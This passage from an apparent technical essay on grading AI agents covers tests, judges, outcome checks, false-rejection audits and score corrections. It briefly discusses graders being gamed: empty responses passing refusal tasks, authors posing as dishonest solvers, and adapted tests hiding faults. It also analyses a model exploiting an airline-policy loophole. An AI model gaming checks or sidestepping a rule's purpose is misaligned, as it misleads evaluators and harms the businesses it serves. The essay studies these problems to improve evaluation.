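    for x in range(p):
        assert (x in roots) == (pow(x, n, p) == a % p)
```

`pow(x, n, p)` is the remainder when xⁿ is divided by p, so the last line checks that each number from 0 to p − 1 is in the list exactly when it is a root. The test needs no answer key and doesn't depend on the algorithm or the order of the roots. The `or []` lets a program return either nothing or an empty list when there are no roots.

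Which bugs a test can catch depends on the property it checks. An obvious property, that every number in the list is a root, would not catch the bug in the issue, which is a missing root. Even a function that returns an empty list satisfies it. Similarly, a sorting program that always returns an empty list passes a test that checks only whether the output is in order. The test also has to check that nothing is missing.

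The choice of inputs matters just as much. Every value of p in this test is prime. Adding 15 would require support for non-prime numbers, and the test would then reject the same solutions as the original SymPy tests. A generator can easily produce inputs the task never covered, and the test will then penalise solvers for how they handled them.

#### Write a judge for tasks with many valid outputs

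Some tasks have several correct answers that are not equivalent. For example, a program that manages a pool of memory buffers may hand out any free one. Programming contests often set such problems and grade them with a small program, called a checker or special judge, that tests whether each answer meets the problem's requirements.

Suppose the task is to find the positions of two different items in a list that add up to a target, and the list always contains such a pair. For [2, 4, 3, 3] and a target of 6, positions 0 and 1 are correct and so are 2 and 3. A judge can test any answer:

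```python
def judge(numbers, target, answer):
    i, j = answer
    in_range = 0 <= min(i, j) and max(i, j) < len(numbers)
    return in_range and i != j and numbers[i] + numbers[j] == target
```

Even a short judge is easy to get wrong. In Python, position −1 means the last item, so without the range check, the judge would accept −1 and 3 as two different positions, although both refer to the same 3 in the list. An author might also write `i < j` instead of `i != j`, which would reject the answer (1, 0) even though the task didn't say which position comes first. A judge is worth testing with several correct and several wrong answers before using it on anyone's work.

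#### Compare behaviour with the reference on many inputs

For many tasks, nobody can write down a complete property, but a reference solution exists. *Differential testing* runs both programs on the same inputs and compares what they do. This test gives two queues the same random series of operations:

```python
for seed in range(1000):
    rng = random.Random(seed)
    queue, reference, size = Queue(), ReferenceQueue(), 0
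    for item in range(50):
        if size > 0 and rng.random() < 0.5:
            assert queue.remove() == reference.remove()
            size -= 1
        else:
            queue.add(item)
            reference.add(item)
            size += 1
```

The test never checks the stored data, so it accepts both a queue made of two stacks and one made of a list. It covers far more situations than an example with three items would. It never removes an item from an empty queue, because the specification in the earlier example left the type of error open, so the two programs could raise different errors and both be correct.

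That restriction is essential because differential testing treats everything the reference does as correct, including its bugs and accidental choices. If the reference is the fixed Django date widget and the inputs include enormous years, the test will require "0-0-0" just as the original test did, but on more inputs. The method works best when the old behaviour is the specification, for example when the task is to make a program faster without changing its results. For other tasks, the author should limit the inputs to those for which the specification determines the answer, and compare outputs as loosely as the specification allows.

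### Tests that a language model adapts to each solution

All of these techniques need an entry point for the tests, such as a program, function or web address, whose name every solver knows. A request for a new feature may not provide one. Benchmark designers can invent the names and put them in the task, as Deng and colleagues did, but this makes the task long and takes design decisions away from the solver. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) instead uses short requests and tests that change to fit each solution.

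The SWE-Bench Pro task about looking up books has an instruction of about 6,000 characters, including roughly 39 names from the code. Snorkel AI contrasts this with one of its own requests, which has 639 characters and no names from the code.

One of Snorkel's tasks comes from Harbor, a program for running evaluations of AI agents. The solver has to make Harbor able to run tasks with several steps. In the original change, Harbor recognises such a task by a folder called `steps`. The developer could just as well have called it `phases`, and a test that creates a folder called `steps` would fail every solution that used that name instead. Snorkel's *validation agent* deals with this as follows.

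1. An expert writes a recipe in general terms, for instance: create a task with several steps, run it, and check that the steps run in order and that their scores are combined correctly.
2. The validation agent, a language model that can use tools, reads the recipe and the submitted code. It finds out what this solution calls the folder and writes a test script to match.
3. A second language model reviews the script, and the agent revises it if something is missing. The reviewer can also throw out the attempt if the script is invalid or if the agent seems to be helping the solution pass.
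4. The script runs on several cases without any language model involved.

Ordinary tests still cover everything with a known interface. In the Harbor task, for example, a fixed test checks that single-step tasks work as before.

Snorkel also restricts what the recipes may test. They can cover behaviour that the request asks for, practices in the existing code that affect how it works, and general good practice with no defensible alternative. For example, a web service that could return 20 million items at once should split them into pages even if the request doesn't mention it. The recipes can't test the name of a folder, because it falls into none of these groups.

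Mutagent, the tool Lu and colleagues describe for adapting FrontierCode's tests on complex tasks, works in a similar way. A language model makes the changes, and then conventional tests run. Mutagent can also edit the application's code instead of the tests, which is riskier because the tests then run on a program that the solver didn't submit.

#### How adaptation can hide a fault

An adapted test can go wrong by adjusting to a mistake as if it were a design choice. Suppose the task is to add a way to transfer money between accounts, and the solver writes this:

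```python
def transfer(source, target, amount):
    source.balance += amount
    target.balance -= amount
```

The signs are the wrong way round, so the function moves money from the target to the source. A model testing a transfer from Alice to Bob will write `transfer(alice, bob, 10)` if it goes by the argument names, and the test will fail as it should. But if it reads the function body and sees that the second account loses money, it may write `transfer(bob, alice, 10)`. Alice's balance then falls by 10 and Bob's rises by 10, so the test passes, even though every other programmer who uses the function will send money in the wrong direction.

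Changes to the application can hide faults in the same way. If a solution defines a function under one name and another part of the program calls it by a different one, the program crashes. A model that renames the function to match the tests may fix the crash without anyone noticing.

Graders can reduce this risk by limiting what the model may adapt. The model should be able to change names, locations and the form of a call, but not the inputs or expected results, which the expert has fixed. The grader could also show it only the solution's documentation and the first line of each function, so that it has to call the code as a real user would. After the test is adapted, the grader could insert a bug into the submitted program and run the test again to see whether it still passes, which would mean that it checks little.

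Snorkel's safeguards partly address this. It runs the validation agent repeatedly on the reference solution, which must always pass, and on an empty one, which must always fail. These are the two easiest cases, so grading them correctly doesn't show whether the agent would accept an unusual correct design or reject a subtle mistake like the reversed transfer. Snorkel says it also tests several reference solutions, which is a better check against false rejections.

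It also checks whether each task is possible by giving a solver much more guidance, and agents solved all but about five of the 100 tasks this way. *Good Benchmarks* recommends the same procedure as a test of fairness. The procedure reveals tasks that nobody could pass, but a guided solver follows the method it was told to use, so its success doesn't show whether the tests would accept other methods.

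#### What is known about how well it works

No one seems to have independently measured how often either tool accepts wrong programs or rejects correct ones. Both companies describe the method in detail, but neither gives an error rate for the adaptation itself. Cognition's figure of 81% fewer errors is for FrontierCode's grading as a whole. Cognition keeps its tasks private, so outsiders can't easily check its tool. Snorkel has published half of its 100 tasks, so outsiders could study its tool.

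Snorkel's team first assumed that a strong coding agent could write the tests from a single prompt, but found that the agents "made mistakes in many different ways". The tests can still reject correct programs when a helper script works only with a particular web address or data format. Verdicts can also vary between runs because language models write and review the tests.

The closest outside evidence concerns tests that models write from the issue alone, without adapting them to each solution. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPATCHTEST*, collected 82,579 patches for 619 tasks and labelled each correct or incorrect using the benchmark's official tests. They then had coding agents write tests for each issue and ran these on all the patches.

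| Model that wrote the tests | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks with every verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 5.5% |

The last column counts a task only if the tests also failed on the old code and passed on the reference solution. SWE-bench applies these two conditions to its own tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests met both on 59.3% of tasks, but on most of those tasks they misjudged at least one other patch.

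The official tests may be too strict or too weak, so not every disagreement is the model's mistake. Lu, Wang and colleagues did remove tasks whose official tests looked weak or tied to one implementation. They also removed tasks for which models easily wrote tests, so these results describe tasks whose tests are harder for models to write.

One of their examples is an issue reporting that Caddy, a web server, fails to start when a setting called `default_bind` contains several addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests required an error message when the setting is empty, which neither the issue nor the official tests require, so they rejected a patch that the official tests accept. They also didn't check the order of the addresses, so they accepted a patch that the official tests reject. But the issue doesn't specify an order either, so the model's tests may be fairer on that point.

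Adaptation should help with the false rejections caused by a name or format that differs from what the tests expected. It would not have helped in the Caddy case, where the model invented a requirement. Snorkel's recipes are meant to prevent that by having an expert decide what to test, so that the model only works out how to test it. *VerifierBench* (2026) has a setup that could help measure false rejections more directly. An agent writes a checker, which can receive a submitted patch and a copy of the project and run the project's code. The benchmark then tries the checker on solutions already labelled as correct or wrong. The same procedure would work for mutagent or the validation agent if the correct solutions included designs quite unlike the reference.

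## Grading agents by what they leave behind

A tester can rerun a program on new inputs, but an agent that handles a customer's complaint acts once, and the grader has two kinds of evidence. The *transcript* is the full record of the run, including every message, tool call and intermediate result. The *outcome* is the state the agent leaves behind, such as a database record or a file. Anthropic points out that an agent may end the transcript with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome depends on whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

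### One refund, several routes

Suppose a customer received a broken lamp and wants her $80 back. Company policy requires the agent to verify her identity before paying and allows refunds of up to $100. The author of the check does the task once and copies the sequence of tool calls:

1. `verify_identity`
2. `get_order`
3. `fetch_policy`
4. `process_refund`
5. `send_confirmation`

Another agent reads the policy first, then verifies the customer, and looks up her order twice because she first gave the wrong number. It refunds the same $80 and sends the same confirmation. A check that requires the original sequence of steps fails this agent, even though the outcome is correct for both the customer and the company. Anthropic's engineers found such checks too rigid because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers didn't expect.

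A check of the final records accepts both routes:

```python
new = [r for r in after.refunds if r not in before.refunds]
assert all(r.order == 1042 and r.status == "processed" for r in new)
assert sum(r.amount for r in new) == 80
assert after.tickets[77].status == "resolved"
```

Here `before` and `after` are copies of the database from the start and end of the run. This check also catches an agent that makes all five calls in the right order and gets an error from the refund tool, but still tells the customer that her money is on its way.

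The check covers only a few fields. If it compared the whole database with a copy from the author's run, it would reject nearly every agent, because the time of the refund, its reference number and the wording of any notes vary between runs.

Anthropic's example of a refund grader combines several methods to show what is available. It checks the final records, requires three tool calls in any order and limits the conversation to ten turns. Someone who copied all of these checks could reject good work. An agent that confirms the refund in the chat might never call `send_confirmation`, and a customer who needs several messages to find her order number can make a good agent exceed ten turns. The number of turns is worth recording, but failing an agent for it is fair only if the task sets a limit.

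### Matching the arguments of a tool call

Some graders also compare the arguments, the values that the agent passes to each tool. Suppose the expected call is

`process_refund(order="1042", amount=80, currency="USD", reason="damaged item")`

An exact comparison would reject all of these differences:

| What the agent does differently | Why the refund is the same |
|---|---|
| Leaves out `currency` | The tool uses dollars by default |
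| Writes `amount="80.00"` | The tool converts the text to a number |
| Writes `order="#1042"` | The tool removes the # sign |
| Writes `reason="lamp arrived broken"` | The tool stores the reason as free text |

Each reason depends on how the tool works. If another version treated a missing currency as euros, the first difference would be a real mistake. The grader should fill in defaults and convert values exactly as the tool does, or compare the requests that the tool logs after making these changes. Calls that only read data rarely need any comparison, because searching for "lamp" instead of "desk lamp" doesn't affect the customer as long as the agent finds her order.

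Checking for a range is often better than checking for an exact value. Anthropic's refund example accepts any amount up to $100, but it applies that limit to each call, so an agent could make two refunds of $60 and still pass. Adding up the refunds in the final records would catch this. Anthropic's example for a coding agent requires a `read_file` call on a file in a particular folder. An agent that read the same file with a shell command would fail, even if it then fixed the bug.

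### Outcome checks can be overspecified too

A test that checks the outcome can still require a detail the task doesn't specify. Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of technical tasks such as building a Linux kernel. Anthropic describes an audit of the benchmark, which showed that a task may ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests look for the file in one place. An agent that saves a working script elsewhere fails.

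The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues compiled after studying 17 benchmarks, has three rules for checks of a final state:

- The check should accept every state that a successful agent could leave behind.
- It should also examine parts of the state that the task gives no reason to change.
- The required state should be complex enough that an agent can't reach it by a trivial or random change.

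The first rule prevents false rejections, and the other two prevent false acceptances. Comparing the result with a single reference file usually breaks the first rule. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) criticises such a comparison in OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark in which agents operate desktop software. In one task, the agent has to find an approval letter among decoys and compile a checklist from ten files. The grader compares the result with one reference file and gives a score of 0 or 1. A leading model got 0, while two weaker ones got 1. In a meeting-scheduling task, a small difference in formatting or timing also reduces the score to 0.

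These cases are weaker evidence than they seem. Shi and colleagues don't say what was wrong with the leading model's checklist, which may have contained a real error. Scheduling a meeting at the wrong time may also deserve a failing grade. The researchers work for Scale AI, which builds its own graders.

They did find serious faults in some of those graders, which accepted wrong answers. Coding models had written 603 checks, and all of them gave the reference answer full marks. For 38 tasks, the researchers then changed the most important number in the finished document, and none of the checks failed it. The document kept its perfect score in 25 cases and lost between 0.4% and 10.7% in the other 13. Shi and colleagues recommend failing any document with a wrong headline figure and giving partial credit for the rest. A grader can then be flexible about layout without accepting a report that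 has the wrong total.

Outcome checks can also stop working when a website changes. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks in the original OSWorld had broken for this reason. Many of its checks look for a particular element in a page's code, and the sites had since changed their layout, addresses or functions. The researchers estimate that the broken tasks lowered one agent's score on the 46 tasks by 28 percentage points. This equals the share of tasks that had broken, so the estimate holds only if the agent would pass all 13 after they were repaired.

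#### Text answers in WebArena

WebArena is a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of realistic websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. *WebChoreArena* (2025) uses the same kinds of check and describes them. For a text answer, the checker requires an exact match with the answer key, looks for the key anywhere in the answer, or uses a language model to judge whether the two mean the same thing. For other tasks, it checks the final web address or reads particular elements of the page.

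An agent was asked which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine. It replied with a full sentence that named Acadia National Park, and the checker rejected it because the answer key was only "Acadia National Park". A checker that looked for the key anywhere in the answer would accept that sentence, but it would also accept a list of every national park in the United States. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this loose matching and an unreliable model judge inflated WebArena scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

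### How often the checks reject successful runs

The Acadia example comes from *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025). Experts reviewed 1,302 runs by four models on five web benchmarks, and their verdicts were compared with those of the official rules. The rules accepted only 55.9% of the runs the experts judged successful, and wrongly rejected the other 44.1%. Of the runs the rules accepted, the experts judged 83.8% successful.

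Two studies from 2026 reviewed only runs that the official checks had failed. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on 165 WebArena tasks with four set-ups. They overturned a failure only if there was evidence, beyond the agent's own claim to have finished, that it had met the task's requirements. For example, they accepted answers with harmless extra words, or with items in a different order when the task didn't specify one. They overturned 47 failures in total, and the number of successes with the best set-up rose from 51 to 63.

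*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 failed runs from five benchmarks. Sixteen were false rejections, and another seven failed because the task was broken.

| Study | Share of successful runs rejected | Share of rejected runs that were successful |
|---|---|---|
| Lù and colleagues, all five benchmarks | 44% | Not reported |
| Lù and colleagues, WebArena only | About 46% | About 24% |
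| Gan and colleagues, WebArena-Lite | 16–25% | 8–11% |
| Dong and colleagues, all five benchmarks | Unknown, as they reviewed no accepted runs | 11% |
| Dong and colleagues, WebArena only | Unknown | 22% (5 of 23) |

The second row is an estimate from the published averages. The experts judged about 38% of WebArena runs successful. The rules accepted 26% of runs, and 79% of those were successful, or 21% of all runs. The rules therefore rejected 17 or 18 of every 38 successful runs, which made up about 24% of all the runs they rejected. This is close to Dong and colleagues' 22%, but the two figures are not independent because both use WebArena runs from the same collection.

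Gan and colleagues' figures are lower, perhaps because they tested a newer model or required stronger evidence. They also reviewed only failures, so their first column is based on the assumption that every run the checker accepted was successful.

Wrong rejections lowered some agents' scores more than others. On WebArena, GPT-4o scored 25.6% under the official rules and 42.3% when experts graded it, while Qwen2.5-VL scored 29.5% and 33.3%. The official scores therefore ranked the weaker agent higher.

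#### Repair the check or the task?

Distinguishing outcome validity from task validity helps to decide whether the check or the task needs repair. Dong and colleagues describe a WebArena run in which the agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the checker marked the answer wrong. The agent had succeeded, so the problem is outcome validity and the check needs repair. In an OSWorld task, the agent had to report the battery level of a virtual computer that had no battery data. No agent could succeed, so the task itself is invalid and a more flexible check would not help.

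WorkArena's checks inspect database records in business software, and none of the 24 failed runs sampled from it was a false rejection. This is encouraging, but if 10% of the rejections were wrong, a sample of 24 would still contain none about 8% of the time. Checks on records can also still miss acceptable outcomes. On WorkArena++, which has harder tasks, Lù and colleagues' experts counted about twice as many successes as the official rules did.

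Language models that judge the transcript more often make the opposite mistake, accepting runs that failed. The GPT-4o judge in Lù and colleagues' comparison accepted 83.1% of successful runs, but only 69.8% of the runs it accepted were successful. In one run that it wrongly accepted, the task was to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put the cereal in the shopping cart, but the judge concluded that the agent had bought it. A check for an order in the shop's database would have caught this error.

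#### How WebArena Verified repairs the checks

*WebArena Verified* describes a repaired version of the benchmark, made after a review of all 812 tasks. It tells agents to answer in JSON, a structured text format, with separate fields for the type of task, whether it succeeded and any data they found. In an example from ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, an agent reports monthly orders for "Jan", "Feb" and "March", and the checker converts these to full month names before comparing them with the answer key. The new format also catches a failure that the original check accepted, in which an agent opens the right page but never reports the data.

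The new version checks navigation and changes to a site by examining the requests the browser sends to the site instead of elements on the page, so a new layout is less likely to break the check. For the one agent tested, the repairs reduced false rejections by about 11%. If that is a relative reduction, most false rejections remain.

The new checks also depend on how the agent works. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) compares agents that use a browser with agents that use a site's API. Some of the new checks didn't fit the API agents, so the researchers kept the corrected task descriptions but built a common grader for both kinds. Requiring a browser request is reasonable when the task is to open a page, but when the task is to change an order, the order itself is better evidence.

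### An instruction that cost agents points

METR measures an AI model's *time horizon*, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. Anthropic reports that several of METR's tasks asked agents to improve something until it reached a stated score, but the grader required a higher score. If the target is 90 and the check is `score > 90`, an agent that stops at 90 as instructed fails, while one that ignores the target and continues to 95 passes. Claude models lost points this way to models that paid less attention to the instruction.

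An error like this is especially misleading because it penalises a quality that users want. Running a reference solution wouldn't reveal the error if that solution scored 95. The fix is to accept 90 or tell the agent to exceed it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and revised the definitions of 40 others, usually because they had confusing descriptions, had scoring errors or were easy to cheat on. METR doesn't say how many had the threshold problem.

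### A loophole in an airline's policy

τ²-bench tests customer-service agents. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to help while following a written policy. In a task about booking a flight, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy and used it to help the customer. The benchmark failed it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, argues that the model had actually found a better solution for the user.

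Whether that was a false rejection depends on the policy's purpose. Suppose an airline forbids changes to its cheapest tickets but lets customers upgrade them, and upgraded tickets can be changed. An agent could upgrade a customer's ticket and then switch her to another flight. On one reading, this is excellent service, because the agent uses only actions that the policy permits, the customer gets the flight she needs, and the airline is paid for the upgrade. A check that requires the agent to refuse would then be overspecified.

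The other reading is that the airline sells cheap tickets on the condition that customers can't change them, and the upgrade gets around that condition. A human employee who noticed the loophole might ask a manager before using it. An agent that uses every loophole it finds could be expensive for the airline, even if every customer is happy.

The first reading is better for a benchmark that gives the agent only the written policy and no way to ask about it. If the agent can consult a manager, the author could reasonably require it to ask in doubtful cases, but the policy should state that requirement. To test whether agents respect the purpose of a rule, the author has to state that purpose. In the example, one more sentence would be enough: "An upgrade does not make a ticket changeable."

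Requiring a refusal can also make a task too easy. τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, includes requests that the agent should turn down, and the agent passes those tasks if the database is unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks and beat an agent based on GPT-4o. This is a failure of task validity, because an agent can pass without knowing any of the airline's rules. The grader should also check that the agent told the customer why it couldn't help.

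### When the steps matter

The final records can't show everything that matters. An agent might refund the right amount without verifying the customer's identity, email her address to a stranger, or charge her card before she agrees and reverse the charge a minute later. In all three cases, the final refund and ticket can look correct. The grader needs the transcript to check whether the agent took a forbidden action, failed to get required consent, or caused other harm.

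These requirements can be written as limits that apply to any route:

| Aim | One required route | Limit on any route |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the account | The first call is `verify_identity` | The agent verifies the customer before paying her |
| Obtain consent | The fourth message asks "Do you agree?" | The customer agrees to the amount before any charge |
| Limit spending | One call refunds exactly $80 | All refunds together are at most $100 |
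| Protect other customers | The agent makes only the five expected calls | Other customers' records stay the same, and nobody else receives her data |

The first limit means that for every refund to a customer at step t, there must be an earlier step s < t at which the agent verified that customer. A short loop can check this:

```python
verified = set()
for call in calls:
    if call.tool == "verify_identity" and call.succeeded:
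        verified.add(call.customer)
    if call.tool == "process_refund" and call.succeeded:
        assert call.customer in verified
```

The agent may read the policy before or after verifying the customer, and it may look up the order any number of times. The loop skips refunds the system refused, because no money moved. If the policy forbids even attempting a refund before verification, the author can remove the second `call.succeeded`.

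A grader should check that a step took effect. CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on websites, includes an attack that makes a database pause and learns something from the delay. Its grader looked for the command `SLEEP` in the database log, but the command can appear there without running. Zhu and colleagues found that this check inflated scores by 32.5%.

Consent is harder to check with code because customers can word their agreement in many ways. A language model can judge whether the customer agreed, and Anthropic recommends letting such a judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the evidence. The question should be narrow, such as whether the customer accepted a $40 charge before the agent made it. If the question is whether the agent "handled consent properly", the judge may add its own requirements.

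Graders should usually judge side effects separately from success. Lù and colleagues' experts did this, so an agent that bought the right product along with several irrelevant ones could get credit for the purchase and a mark against it for the rest. A side effect should fail the whole run only if the task forbids it or it breaks an obvious convention, such as not deleting other customers' accounts.

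Some tasks also prescribe a method, such as making a drawing with a particular tool in a design program. Dong and colleagues note that checking only the finished drawing would be too lenient, since an agent could produce the same result with a different tool. The grader should check that the agent used the prescribed tool but accept any order of clicks.

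## Estimating how many correct solutions a check rejects

Gan et al. and Dong et al. reviewed only failed runs, so their audits can't give an agent's true success rate. Reviewing some of the passing runs too would allow an estimate of that rate.

### The procedure, in order

1. Before releasing the benchmark, write a correct solution that differs from the reference as much as the specification allows. Use different names, a different order and different error messages wherever the task leaves them open. If this solution fails, change one detail back at a time to find out which requirement is responsible.
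2. After agents have attempted the tasks, draw one random sample from the failures and another from the passes.
3. Shuffle the two samples together and remove the verdicts. Give the reviewers the specification and the full record of each attempt.
4. Have at least two people judge each attempt independently, and ask a third to settle disagreements.
5. Report the share of wrong verdicts in each sample with an interval, and combine the two into an estimate of the true success rate.

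Lu and colleagues also have the task's author do the opposite of the first step, acting as a lazy or dishonest programmer who tries to get a wrong or unfinished solution past the grader. These trials find faults but don't give an error rate, because they cover only the solutions that one author thought of.

When a benchmark is small, its developers can review every failure instead of a sample. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research, reviewed every failure among 168 attempts by GPT-6 Astra and found that nine had been wrongly marked as failures, which made the pass rate about 5 percentage points too low. The review began by asking each task's author to explain where the agent had failed and why. That question assumes the agent did fail, so the review may have missed other attempts that were wrongly marked.

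#### Why reviewers shouldn't see the verdict

*PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics* warns that extra information can produce "a high but biased agreement" between a diagnostic test and the standard used to judge it. The same bias occurs in AI evaluation. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the labelling form showed people a model judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this biases their labels towards that verdict.

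The reviewers in Dong and colleagues' audit did not see one another's labels, but they could not be blind to the checker's verdict because the checker had failed all 150 runs. An audit can hide the verdict by mixing in runs that the checker passed.

#### Why one reviewer isn't enough

Two groups of people and two language models each reviewed the same 104 runs from that audit. The share of failures they blamed on the benchmark ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% across the four reviews. The two human groups agreed on 85.6% of the runs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.59 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). These runs were harder to judge than average because they included every run on which the two models had disagreed.

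Written rules help reviewers. Gan and colleagues' reviewers looked first at the state of the website, then at screenshots and the final answer, and last at the agent's own notes. They recorded the evidence for every correction and sent doubtful cases to a second reviewer. For *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), a repaired benchmark of data-processing tasks, reviewers judged whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault in a sample of 50 items, and their agreement reached a kappa of 0.85. The paper acknowledges that reasonable people might disagree about whether a specification is unclear or merely allows several formats.

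Reviewers also need all the evidence. When Dong and colleagues took the screenshots away from their two model reviewers, one found 8 false rejections instead of 14 and the other found 6 instead of 10.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent makes 200 attempts, of which 120 pass and 80 fail. Its reported score is 60%. The reviewers read 40 attempts from each group.

| Checker's verdict | Attempts | Reviewed | Wrong verdicts | Estimated correct solutions |
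|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 120 | 40 | 2 (5%) | 95% of 120 = 114 |
| Fail | 80 | 40 | 10 (25%) | 25% of 80 = 20 |
| Total | 200 | 80 | 12 | 134 |

The estimated true success rate is 134/200, or 67%.

Each sample should be scaled up separately, because failures make up half of the reviewed attempts but only 40% of all attempts. Pooling the samples would give 48 correct solutions out of 80, or 60%, which would wrongly suggest that the reported score was right. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage data analysis, similarly sampled partly by the scorer's verdict, had experts judge the cases blind, and then weighted the results to match the whole population.

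#### How uncertain is the estimate?

Forty cases is a small sample. If a share f of n reviewed cases has some property, the Wilson interval for the true share is

(f + z²/2n ± z × √(f(1 − f)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 10 correct solutions among 40 failures, the interval is about 14% to 40%. For 2 wrong solutions among 40 passes, it is about 1% to 17%. The formula also gives sensible results when the reviewers find nothing. With no wrong verdicts among 40, the interval still extends to 9%.

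The uncertainty of the combined estimate comes from both samples. Its standard error is approximately

√(0.6² × 0.05 × 0.95/40 + 0.4² × 0.25 × 0.75/40) = 0.034.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives 6.7 percentage points, so the true success rate is probably between 60% and 74%. This interval is barely narrow enough to show that the reported score is too low. Halving its width would take about four times as many reviews.

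This calculation treats the attempts as independent. If the 200 attempts are five attempts at each of 40 tasks, one bad test can cause five wrong rejections, and the interval should be wider. Many of the cases in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) similarly came from the same scientific papers, so it drew whole papers at random, with replacement, and recalculated the estimate. It repeated this 10,000 times and reported the range that contained the middle 95% of the results. A benchmark's designer can do the same with whole tasks.

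### Correcting a score with known error rates

The same estimate can be written in terms of the checker's two error rates. Let p be the true success rate, q the reported rate, r the false rejection rate and a the false acceptance rate. The passes consist of correct solutions that the checker accepts, p(1 − r), and wrong ones that it accepts, (1 − p)a:

q = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a = a + p(1 − a − r).

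Solving for p gives

p = (q − a) / (1 − a − r).

In the example, the checker rejected an estimated 20 of 134 correct solutions, so r is 14.9%. It accepted 6 of 66 wrong ones, so a is 9.1%. Then

p = (0.600 − 0.091) / (1 − 0.091 − 0.149) = 0.509 / 0.760 = 0.67.

The two methods have to agree, because both use the same estimates. The match confirms the arithmetic but adds no new evidence.

The formula is more useful for scoring a second agent. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges and explains which figures carry over from one group to another. If the checker treats correct solutions alike whoever wrote them, r and a stay the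 same for a new agent, but the share of failures that are really correct changes.

If a second agent scores 80% with the same checker, the formula puts its true success rate at 93%. For the first agent, 5% of passes were wrong and 25% of failures were correct, but these percentages don't apply to the second. A stronger agent produces more correct solutions for the checker to reject, and fewer wrong ones. Using the first agent's percentages would give an estimate of only 81%.

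A checker's false rejection rate can differ between agents. On WebArena, the official rules lowered GPT-4o's score by far more points than Qwen2.5-VL's. An agent whose habits match the test author's has a lower false rejection rate, so correcting its score with another agent's higher rate will overestimate its ability. If a decision depends on the score, it is worth reviewing a fresh sample for each agent.

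#### When the correction breaks down

The formula divides by 1 − a − r. This divisor is small when a checker barely distinguishes correct solutions from incorrect ones, which makes the result unstable, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. When both error rates are 40%, the divisor is 0.2, so a 2-point error in the reported score becomes a 10-point error in the corrected score.

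Reviewing too few cases causes similar problems. Edwards and colleagues correct a survey in which 5.3% of pregnant women tested positive for HIV. The corrected figure is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 points, largely because the study that measured the test's accuracy included only 32 women without HIV. For one dataset in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one of the error rates was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected results were negative.

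Comparing two corrected scores is harder still, because each has its own error. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used 48 reviewed cases for each of two conditions, and the 95% interval for the difference between their scores ran from −15 to +20 percentage points.

The formula can also give a success rate above 100%. With the error rates from the example, a reported score of 90% would become 106%. This can happen by chance, but often it means that the error rates don't apply to that agent.

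### Why false rejections weigh more as agents improve

A check can wrongly reject only correct solutions, and a weak agent produces few of them. The table below uses the same error rates throughout.

| True success rate | Reported score | Share of failures that are really correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 2% |
| 40% | 39% | 10% |
| 67% | 60% | 25% |
| 95% | 81% | 76% |

The weakest agent's score is too high because most of its solutions are wrong and the checker accepts some of them. The strongest agent's score is too low because the checker rejects some of its correct solutions. Lee and colleagues show that the two errors cancel when the true success rate is a/(a + r), which is about 38% here. A benchmark can therefore be roughly accurate when it is published and become too harsh as agents improve, even if no one changes the tests.

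Scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 are consistent with this. In Anthropic's tests, its model Claude Mythos Preview scored 82% on the standard version and 92.1% with repaired tasks and a four-hour time limit. GPT-5.4 went from 68.3% to 75.3%. More than half of the stronger model's failures disappeared, compared with about a fifth of the weaker model's. Anthropic made both changes at once, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the repairs and how much from the extra time.

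#### What this means for safety decisions

OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent a safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough to deploy. Suppose a developer has promised extra security measures for any model that can complete 65% of a set of hacking tasks. The agent in the worked example would score 60%, so the developer would not have to add the measures, even though the agent's estimated success rate is 67%.

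The table suggests that this error grows as models approach dangerous levels of ability. Evaluators who want to rule out a capability should therefore compare the threshold with the upper end of the interval, 74% in the example, rather than with the reported score or even the best estimate.

### Selection in audits

The best-known figure for faulty tests is 59.4%, from OpenAI's February audit, but it applies only to the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. It amounts to 82 tasks, so if the reviewers were right, at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty. The 49 tasks with overly narrow tests make up about 10% of the benchmark.

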